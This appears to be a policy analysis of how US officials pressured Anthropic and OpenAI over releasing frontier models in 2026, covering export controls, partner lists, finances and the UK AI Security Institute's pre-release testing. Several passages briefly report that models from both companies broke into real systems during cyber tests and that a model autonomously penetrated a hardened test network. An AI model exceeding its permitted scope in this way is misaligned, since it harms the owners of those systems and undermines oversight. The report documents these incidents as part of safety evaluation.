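Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Lawyers doubted both, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why.

The main doubt was whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote access to software as outside export controls. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not yet have the power to restrict it. The military intelligence rule also applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas Lutnick's directive covered foreigners from every country.

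Commerce could answer that access gives away some of the technology, because a user can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes finished programs, even though an engineer can reconstruct source code from them with enough work.

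Others objected to the procedure. A congressional letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), called the directive a significant new application of export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the directive had not gone through a review by other agencies and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

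These doubts about the order's legality gave Anthropic little protection. A customer with employees in Canada went to court on 23 June, but litigation takes months, and a company that defies an export control in the meantime risks prosecution. Anthropic negotiated, but it complied within hours and took a commercial product away from its users.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the danger justified the directive. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that officials had acted reluctantly. Anthropic later reported that weaker models could find the same flaws and reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Even if Anthropic was right about the risk, any developer would have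 been worried that officials issued a legal order the same day the company refused their request.

### How access returned, and what limits remained

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the requirement for everyone else, and for Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

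On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong.

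Mythos 5 returned on different terms. Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations and continued to "coordinate with the government" on access for other partners, including foreign ones. The government therefore kept some say over who could use the model after the formal controls ended. Anthropic used very similar language when it launched Mythos 5.1 in September. The limit did not exclude every foreign organisation, since AISI was running Mythos 5 in July.

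Anthropic also made new commitments to Washington, though some continued existing work. It would give government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its own engineers working alongside the testers. It would also notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share threat reports before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government testing. None of these commitments gave the United States exclusive access or a veto over other testers, so Anthropic could have kept them all and still given AISI its models.

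Lutnick wrote on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The word "approve" seems inconsistent with the administration's statement that it does not license models.

### The request to OpenAI

About two weeks after the directive, ONCD and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it, a source told Axios.

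OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer or to limit the first group to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Its executives could not explain how officials chose the companies. They said in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* that OpenAI sent the government a list and got feedback.

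OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it agreed to a limited preview because it believed this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It apparently expected to reach the general public sooner by agreeing than by refusing. It also complained that such a process kept the best tools from users, defenders and "global partners".

No report mentions a threat in this case, but OpenAI had reason to cooperate without one. Anthropic, its main rival, had turned down a similar request less than two weeks earlier and lost two models within hours. But OpenAI had been working with officials on the release before that happened, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. A source told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. If so, the model's abilities mattered more than which company had made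 it.

### The June executive order

On 2 June, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies would also design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such models and work with it on choosing "trusted partners" for early access.

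Under the order's text, the government would have a model for up to 30 days before the developer released it to "other trusted partners", though news reports usually described the period as 30 days before public release. If AISI counts as such a partner, the order already put American testers first, and the September request largely applied it. That would fit the senior official's remark to Politico that US-first review was existing policy.

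But this reading is uncertain. The order does not mention foreign testers, and its stated purpose for giving partners early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which is different from AISI's job. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a one-week review would comply with the order.

The order's clause against licensing doesn't stop officials from using another law to require a licence. Before the order, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press. The clause only rules out reading the section on frontier models as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Elsewhere in the order, President Trump preserved the agencies' existing legal powers and stated that nobody could enforce the order against the government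 in court.

Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export control law within two weeks of the order. This did not break the clause, but it showed that the order was no guarantee that a company would never need a licence.

### CAISI, partner lists and the closed-model review

Axios reported in May that the Commerce Department had renegotiated both companies' testing agreements with CAISI to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the president's AI action plan. No penalty for leaving the agreements is publicly known, but they give Commerce information that it can use elsewhere. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis before the directive, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. A developer that voluntarily gives CAISI a model may therefore be supplying the evidence for a legal restriction on it. CAISI's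 opinion can also help a company, as its praise for Fable 5's safeguards presumably did.

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI finds. The June order had called for such a body, in voluntary collaboration with industry. According to CNBC's sources, as relayed by Constantin, the White House would also use Gold Eagle to approve which companies could use new models. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had previously chosen their own partners for Project Glasswing and Daybreak, would need explicit approval for those lists. A White House official denied that the government provides "approvals for AI releases" and said participation was voluntary.

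Two unnamed people describe this control, and one unnamed official disputes it. The two people's account is more believable, at least for the most capable cyber models, because the government had already decided or influenced who received Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. No report says whether either company asked permission to include AISI.

The deadline for the voluntary framework passed on 1 August without an announcement. Three days later officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to finalise a security review. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* cites people familiar with the meeting as saying the review would cover only closed models. The exemption for open models was probably meant to help American developers compete with Chinese ones, but it left OpenAI and Anthropic among the few companies under review. Martijn Rasser of the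 Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that a voluntary system like this "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of developers, TechCentral.ie reported.

### The federal inquiry and the Accord

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating both companies in the summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had issued subpoenas, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A subpoena is legally binding, and answering one costs money even if the company has done nothing wrong. The inquiry may have made both companies more cautious in September, though no public evidence connects it with AISI.

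On 29 September, five days after Politico's story, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. In December six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The Accord can't explain what either company did with its models earlier in September unless negotiations had already begun.

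### Which company was more exposed

Anthropic was more exposed, mainly because the government had already acted against it.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain designation, March | Lost military business | None reported | Purchasing decision, backed by disputed legal authority |
| Request to hold back a model, June | Refused to withdraw Fable 5 | Limited GPT-5.6 | Informal pressure |
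| Export control directive, June | Withdrew both models | None reported | Disputed legal authority |
| Say over partner lists, July | Reported | Reported | Informal pressure |
| Closed-model review, August | Covered | Covered | Voluntary arrangement |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Subpoena | Subpoena | Legal authority |

Anthropic also had more to ask of Washington. It needed the government's cooperation to supply Mythos models to more customers, and according to Bove it still relied heavily on federal contracts despite the Pentagon's ban. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so neither wanted investors to worry that the government might switch off the company's main product.

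OpenAI was less exposed than Anthropic, but still vulnerable. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyber capability, so Astra surely qualified. Whatever legal theory Commerce had used against Anthropic would apply equally to OpenAI. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a record of agreeing and had not yet needed to find out what would happen if it refused.

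### Whether cooperation was voluntary

Officially, the companies decide the timing and scope of their releases, and the White House repeated in July that participation was voluntary.

Some of the evidence supports this. Amodei refused the request to withdraw Fable 5, so officials had to issue a legal directive. OpenAI publicly criticised the GPT-5.6 arrangement, and no report describes it being punished. Both companies also wanted some government involvement for their own reasons. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process was fair, transparent and set out in law. In May, sources at leading AI companies told Axios they wanted the government's help getting defensive tools to cyber defenders faster.

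But Axios also reported at the time that the companies saw cooperation as a way to avoid "more draconian steps". An unnamed person familiar with the June directive called it "a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies "will not screw with the White House". That person may have had an interest in the dispute.

Kessler's testimony is stronger evidence because he spoke on the record and runs the bureau that would enforce a control. Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the June order. He was describing a consequence of declining a voluntary arrangement, which is leverage in the sense used here.

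No statute required the companies to submit models or follow the White House's wishes about AISI, so their cooperation was legally voluntary. They still faced pressure to cooperate, and the official statements are misleading if they imply that a company could refuse without risk.

The risk of refusing the September request is harder to judge. Another shutdown like the one in June seems unlikely. That one cut American users off from Fable 5, angered security experts and lasted only 18 days. In July Sacks complained that restrictions on American models were "how you lose the AI race", and President Trump said he did not want them to put the country second to China. Officials would have had trouble justifying another shutdown over a British safety test.

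Commerce could instead have forbidden transfers only to foreign government testers, although the military intelligence rule is a poor fit for an ally such as Britain. This ban would have inconvenienced few American customers, but it would also have done little to punish the company, which would have lost only the ability to share models with AISI and would have had a legal excuse to give the British.

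Delay was the more realistic threat. Officials could take longer to approve a list of partners or ask for more tests of the next model, without announcing a penalty or giving a court anything to review. In early September this would have hurt Anthropic more, because OpenAI was already releasing Astra to its paying customers while Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over who else could get access to Mythos 5.1.

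## What the companies had at stake with Britain, customers and investors

In September 2026 both companies had stronger commercial reasons to please Washington than London. Anthropic was two months from the largest share sale in history, and a new American restriction could have disrupted it. Britain had no contract or law that could cost either company nearly as much. The companies also had a longer-term commercial reason to keep AISI, because foreign customers had already lost access to Anthropic's best models once and both companies' models had broken into real systems during tests that summer.

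### Commercial exposure

A company's commercial exposure is what it could lose from a particular choice, whether in sales, time, reputation or share price. This is usually much smaller than its whole business in a country, because most customers would stay whatever it chose. The likelihood of a loss matters as well as its size, so a 1% chance of losing $10 billion is about as serious, on average, as a certain loss of $100 million.

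OpenAI and Anthropic could either make AISI wait for American officials or keep giving it models before release. If they made it wait, they risked losing British goodwill, the benefit of AISI's tests and the trust of some foreign customers. Refusing to do so could lose them the cooperation of the US government, which had already shown it could take a model off the market.

Neither company has publicly linked its treatment of AISI to revenue, contracts or a share sale. The sums below come from filings and press reports, but any connection between them and the companies' motives is inferred.

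### Revenue outside the United States

Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a short Chinese wire report on the company's prospectus. That is roughly $1.5 billion. If the share stayed the same, foreign customers paid it about $5.4 billion in the first half of 2026, but the business grew so fast the share may well have changed. There is no public figure for Britain alone.

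Two details in the same wire report suggest that customers could leave fairly easily. Subscriptions brought in less than 20% of revenue, and most of the rest was metered, so customers could cut their bills by sending fewer requests. About 47% of sales went through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google, whose cloud services also offer other developers' models. A company that buys Claude there can switch models without changing its cloud supplier.

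Less is known about OpenAI, which has not published a breakdown of revenue by country, so its foreign and British revenue are both unknown. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to a leaked audited statement described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion in July 2026.

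### Offices, public services and computing in Britain

Both companies were growing in London. In June, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) described them as racing to expand there while the boom squeezed local start-ups. *AI firms double London office space as tech boom fuels property demand* (Koopman, 2026) reported that AI firms overall took more than 700,000 square feet of London offices in the first half of 2026, more than double the total for all of 2025. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees worldwide, but it is unclear how many of them, or of OpenAI's staff, worked in Britain.

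These offices gave the companies a reason to stay on good terms with ministers, who control work visas, among other things. But the British government wants high-paid research jobs, so it is unlikely to drive the companies away over one missed test.

Public services also linked the companies to Britain. Anthropic's 2025 memorandum with Britain was partly a plan to bring Claude into services for citizens, and OpenAI's covered infrastructure, justice and security. Neither is binding, so neither obliges the government to buy anything. The total value of either company's work for the British government is not public.

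A British government contract would have to be very large to affect the decision. Suppose Britain had a contract with Anthropic worth £100 million a year, or about $134 million. Anthropic took in around $185 million a day in the third quarter, so cancelling the contract would have cost it less than one day's revenue each year. Losing a well-known government customer might hurt Anthropic more than losing the money, particularly if other governments followed.

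The largest sum with a British connection is for a possible computing deal. *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback* (Koopman, 2026) reported in October that the British firm Nscale was in talks on a second computing deal with Anthropic, worth $45 billion (£33.5 billion). Anthropic would be the customer. It is unclear where the computers would go, and they may not be in Britain.

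Before a planned data centre is built, the company generally has more bargaining power than the host government. It can still go elsewhere, so ministers try to keep it happy. Once the buildings and machines are in place, the company can't easily move them, and the government has more bargaining power. In September 2026, Britain was still waiting for most of what it hoped to gain from the AI boom.

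### The stock market listings

Anthropic had the most to lose through its planned stock market listing. It sent the Securities and Exchange Commission a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June, and said at the time that it could not go public until the commission had reviewed it. Anthropic was preparing the share sale when it launched Mythos 5.1 and when Politico reported the White House request. It filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October and listed on 19 November. It raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

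A new export control in the autumn could have postponed the sale or lowered the price, and no British official could have done comparable damage. If investors had paid a tenth less per share, the sale would have raised about $8 billion less, which is more than five times Anthropic's foreign revenue in 2025.

Anthropic told investors that it feared this kind of government action. It cited the February order to federal agencies, the Pentagon's designation and the June export restrictions, and warned that similar restrictions could return (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Such measures, it said, could cause "significant reputational harm", whatever their outcome. It wrote that the fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, drop them or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1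 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also warned of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on safety (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, 2026).

Such warnings are weaker evidence than they sound, because companies list every risk they can think of, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for hiding one. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) noted that warnings about policy changes are routine, but Anthropic's were unusual in citing events that had already happened. Those events all concerned the American government, and none of the quoted warnings is about losing Britain's goodwill.

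Investors had limited power over Anthropic's policy. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can choose a majority of the board. Shareholders could pay less for the shares but could not have forced the founders to drop AISI, so if Anthropic complied to protect the listing, that was management's choice.

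The listing may also help explain Anthropic's silence in September. American securities law limits what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares, so lawyers tend to discourage comments on sensitive subjects. But Anthropic published a good deal about its models that month, so the law cannot have prevented every statement.

OpenAI was under less pressure of this kind. It had submitted its own confidential draft by 8 June but had not decided when to list, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Brookhart and colleagues mentioned that by July the press was reporting a delay until 2027. Because the draft was confidential, what OpenAI told regulators about government restrictions was not public either.

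### Customers who fear being cut off

A bank that builds its fraud checks on one model has to rebuild them if it loses access to that model. After a supplier has cut it off once, the bank may keep a second supplier ready, sign shorter contracts or move its most important work elsewhere. The supplier can therefore lose sales even if access never fails again.

In June, Anthropic's customers saw how this could happen. British officials could not get an exemption from the export controls, and Koopman reported growing fears of an AI "kill switch" controlled by Washington. According to Jones, even after the controls ended, people still feared losing the most advanced models without warning.

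The shutdown's effect on sales is hard to find in Anthropic's results. It began in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to $11.555 billion and Anthropic made the only quarterly operating profit shown in its October filing. Most of its other models had stayed on sale, and the two it withdrew were only three days old. Growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed on users' dislike of several Opus models, the quality of OpenAI's Astra and possibly a seasonal lull. Some foreign customers may have left because of the shutdown, but no published data show this.

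It is also unclear whether customers' fear that Washington would switch off a model gave the companies more reason to comply with the White House or to refuse. A British safety test does nothing to prevent a shutoff. If refusing made another export control more likely, a company with many foreign customers had good reason to comply. But a company that let American officials decide which allies could see its models would confirm those customers' fear. That damage would build up over years, whereas the danger from refusing was immediate.

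Customers who wanted protection from US government restrictions needed a model they could download and keep. Moving from Anthropic to OpenAI would not have protected them, because OpenAI had also restricted a model at the administration's request. The best open models were only months behind closed ones in cyber skills, so they were a realistic choice for many buyers. Both American companies would have lost customers if buyers had switched to open models, though only Anthropic had actually cut people off.

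### When one company complies and its rival does not

Suppose American officials need 30 days with a new model and AISI needs 14. A company that gives both the model at once can launch after 30 days. A company that makes AISI wait until the Americans finish, but still wants its results before launch, needs 44 days. The extra two weeks matter because OpenAI and Anthropic each released major models twice in September, about three weeks apart.

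The company that complies can avoid the delay by launching without AISI's test, but it gives up some credibility because only its rival then has a British test to show customers.

Something like this happened at the start of September, when AISI tested Astra but not Mythos 5.1, whatever Anthropic's reasons were. Jones reported both facts in the same article, and the comparison favoured OpenAI. The documented damage to Anthropic was in the press and among British observers. There is no public evidence that it lost a customer, and Mythos 5.1 was not yet available to British customers.

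Refusing alone would have been riskier than refusing together. Washington could hardly shut down both leading American developers while trying to beat China, but it could punish one as a warning. Each company therefore had reason to watch what the other did. Nothing suggests that they discussed the request with each other.

### Outside testing after the break-ins

In the summer of 2026, models from both companies broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The companies were selling the same kind of agents to businesses, which would give the agents passwords, customer data and permission to act. A buyer could reasonably ask who had checked that the agents would stay within their instructions, and assurance from a public body is more persuasive than assurance from the seller.

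Outside testing can also help a company in lawsuits over accidents. Judges and juries often ask whether the company took reasonable care, and a record of independent tests is evidence that it did. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into both companies, which reportedly covers safety incidents, made such records more useful. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so it could have to bear much of the cost itself.

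But test results can also help someone suing the developer. If AISI tells a developer that its model attacks strangers, and the developer launches the model without fixing it, a claimant can use the report to show that the company knew. A test can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, as AISI's own July runs nearly did. A cautious lawyer might advise running fewer tests with open internet access, and Anthropic paused some external cyber tests in August.

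Other bodies could also supply this evidence. An American customer or court would probably give CAISI's tests as much weight as AISI's, and private firms tested both companies' September models. AISI's tests were most useful to customers in Britain and elsewhere who did not want to rely on the American government's assessments. Anthropic had such customers, but they did not set its share price.

### What Britain could offer or threaten

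The best thing Britain could offer the companies was AISI's expertise. Both had found its results useful, and a private tester paid by the developer could not easily match its independence. However, a company could wait a few weeks for this help without losing it permanently.

Ministers could also offer contracts, planning support for data centres and a friendly market. Withdrawing them was a weak threat because it would have hurt British public services and investment, and the sums were small compared with the companies' revenue.

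Legislation was a more serious possibility. Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but in September 2026 ministers still had no power to compel access. Jones reported that a private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel went much further. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor and restrict possible precursors. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support, so this one gave the companies little reason to change their plans.

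Parliament could require a test before a company supplies a model in Britain, but such a law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, the one model that AISI is known to have missed, because Anthropic supplied it only to American organisations. The law might also have encouraged developers to launch later in Britain than elsewhere.

Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, gave it a different kind of influence. The host sets much of the agenda and could include the testing of frontier models. Developers might have welcomed an agreement among many countries to accept one set of tests, because they would not have to repeat the work in every market. But the G20 works by consensus and the United States is a member, so Britain could not have used it to overrule the White House.

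### Staff and safety advocates

Employees can put pressure on an AI company because skilled researchers are hard to replace, but little of the pressure in September concerned outside testing. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the ControlAI bill were about superintelligence. Ruberry reported British fears of an American monopoly on reviews, which were more closely related to testing but did not come from the companies' staff.

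Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer, even if its rivals did not. It would take the other steps under discussion for pacing AI development only together with the rest of the industry. This suggests that Anthropic did not object to outside scrutiny as such, although American evaluators would satisfy the commitment as well as British ones. Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic had understated to investors how much it was willing to pay for safety.

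### The two companies compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.585 billion | $13.07 billion, from a leaked statement |
| Revenue in 2026 | $16.286 billion in the first half | No public filing |
| Share from outside the US | About a third in 2025 | Not public |
| British revenue | Not public | Not public |
| British offices | Expanding; staff numbers unclear | Expanding; staff numbers unclear |
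| Agreement on public services | Claude in services for citizens; not binding | Infrastructure and justice; not binding |
| Listing, as of September | Draft under review; sale two months away | Draft submitted; date undecided |
| Disclosed risk of US restrictions | Yes, citing the June controls | Filing confidential |
| Foreign customers cut off in 2026 | Yes, for 18 days or more | GPT-5.6 limited to approved partners at first |

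Anthropic had more to fear from Washington than OpenAI did, because of its listing and its earlier punishment. It also had more to prove to foreign customers after June and to anyone who had read AISI's report on Mythos 5. A good AISI result for Mythos 5.1 would have helped it a lot, but a bad one would have been damaging weeks before investors saw the prospectus. That risk gave Anthropic a commercial reason to avoid the test even without a White House request, though there is no evidence that it reasoned this way.

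OpenAI had no listing date to protect and was under no export control, so it risked less than Anthropic by letting AISI test Astra. It also gained a favourable comparison with Anthropic, its main competitor. If the White House asked only after that test, though, OpenAI gained this advantage without defying anyone.

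## The reversal in October and whether access returned

The White House dropped its objection in October, and by November AISI was again testing new models from both companies before release. The evidence of this testing is detailed for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra but much less so for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Nothing public shows that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1, which it had missed in September.

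### The reports of 11 and 12 October

The Telegraph published the story on Sunday 11 October. Reuters reported it the same day, attributing it to the Telegraph without confirming it independently. Spokespeople for President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Rozen, 2026). The Straits Times printed the same Reuters story, so the two articles count as one source.

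Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed this the next day. He said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. He also told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. Narayan is a better source than the unnamed officials of September, because he spoke on the record and would have been embarrassed if the companies had withheld their next models. But he was describing an American decision, and neither Rozen nor Stan quotes an American official.

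It is therefore unclear how much the White House gave up. It may have abandoned US-first review altogether, or it may still expect American officials to test first but no longer object to AISI getting a model before its public release. Companies could share models early under either arrangement, so Narayan's statements fit both.

The reversal may also have covered more companies than Politico had named in September. Butcher, summarising the Telegraph, lists Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers whose unreleased models AISI could test again. The White House may have approached Google too, or the newspaper may just have been listing the main developers that AISI works with.

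### Why Washington changed its mind

The Telegraph credited the reversal to Narayan's lobbying behind the scenes. It also knew what he would announce in his speech the next day, so British officials had probably briefed the paper. They had an interest in presenting the reversal as a minister's success, but the account may still be accurate.

British lobbying had failed four months earlier, when Keir Starmer, then prime minister, sought an exemption from the June export controls. Koopman reported that American officials indicated any relaxation was more likely to apply globally than to Britain alone. Britain was asking for much less in October, because AISI wanted the models only for testing, while the June exemption would have opened them to British businesses and the public.

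Narayan gave some of the credit to a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. The summit could have helped ministers win the companies' support, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because only the White House could withdraw the request it had made.

Reuters described the change as a softer American stance on international AI safety, and mentioned the new rule that developers must report security incidents. But that rule is domestic, and President Trump's other statements suggest the opposite. Butcher wrote that Trump thought American developers should largely police themselves, and predicted a clash with Britain over regulation. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*, recalled Trump's view that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American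 models. The administration seems to have changed its mind about this arrangement with Britain, but not about foreign oversight in general.

The White House may also have reversed course because it had met its stated September aim of securing American systems first. If officials had finished that work on the September models, they had no reason to keep AISI waiting. None of the October reports gives this explanation, but it fits the dates. Lobbying probably played a part too, since both the Telegraph and Narayan described British efforts in Washington, but any account of why it worked this time is a guess.

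### Permission, a decision to share and a finished test

When the US government stops objecting, companies are allowed to share a model with AISI, but they still have to decide to do so and provide a version that lets AISI measure what it needs to. AISI then has to finish its tests while the developer can still act on the results. If a developer hands over a model the evening before launch, AISI will learn very little in time.

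The October reports covered only permission. Establishing whether AISI's access returned requires looking at what it did with particular models.

### Mythos 5.1

Permission came too late for an early test of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released 40 days before the Telegraph's story. AISI could still have tested it afterwards.

There is no sign that this happened. AISI published a study of an Anthropic model on 23 October, but the abstract by Järviniemi and colleagues names only Mythos 5. It also mentions similar results in "other models across providers", which could include Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released a successor on 9 November, after which AISI had little reason to spend staff time on the older model.

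### Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2

The successor came in the usual two configurations, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes that the company had recently expanded.

AISI tested this model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which went through Anthropic's system card two days after the release, lists section 6.5.7, "UK AISI Testing", in its contents. Anthropic must therefore have given AISI the model in time for the results to go into the card. This is the clearest evidence that Anthropic had resumed sharing models with AISI, and it came 29 days after the Telegraph's story.

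The section is in the card's alignment chapter, near others on honesty and sandbox escapes, so it probably concerns the model's behaviour, which was also the subject of AISI's most damaging findings about Mythos 5. It is weaker evidence that AISI could measure how well Mythos 5.2 hacks. AISI's results from its hardest cyber test, published on 1 December, included only OpenAI's models, and AISI wrote that it expected to test other labs' models "in the future". AISI may not have had Mythos 5.2 with its cyber safeguards off, or may not have had the model for long enough. It may also have preferred to look at behaviour first, given what had happened in July.

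### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's case is better documented. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November with the cyber safeguards off, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. OpenAI launched the model about five days later. By then, Washington was no longer objecting, and OpenAI had shared a version suitable for measuring the model's abilities.

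The test was a new cyber range called Zero Energy, which AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find, and its simulated company network followed many of the practices that experts recommend to defenders. Success on it is therefore better evidence of what a model could do to a real company than GPT-5.5's two successes on The Last Ones.

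GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. One run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. The other results were these:

| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

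Besides running known hacking tools, the models formed hypotheses, tried experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "critical" for cyber capability. Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that the results do not reflect how the models perform for the public, with their safeguards on. The results are most relevant to what could happen if somebody stole a model or got round its safeguards.

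The median run took 15.4 hours, so AISI could not have fitted 12 runs into four days one after another and must have run several at once. A model as slow as GPT-6 Astra would have needed almost half the period for a typical run, leaving little time to repeat one that went wrong. AISI may have had the model for longer than the test dates suggest. If four days is typical, though, AISI tests models early but has little time to do it.

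AISI published the findings on 1 December, 18 days after finishing the test and about two weeks after customers got the model. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience at once. Officials could have acted on the results privately before publication, but AISI gave companies no public warning before the launch.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Sol alongside Astra. AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team tested only GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so it is unclear whether AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Sol before its release.

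| Model | Released | Did the US still object at release? | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Probably, though the date of the request is unclear | No |
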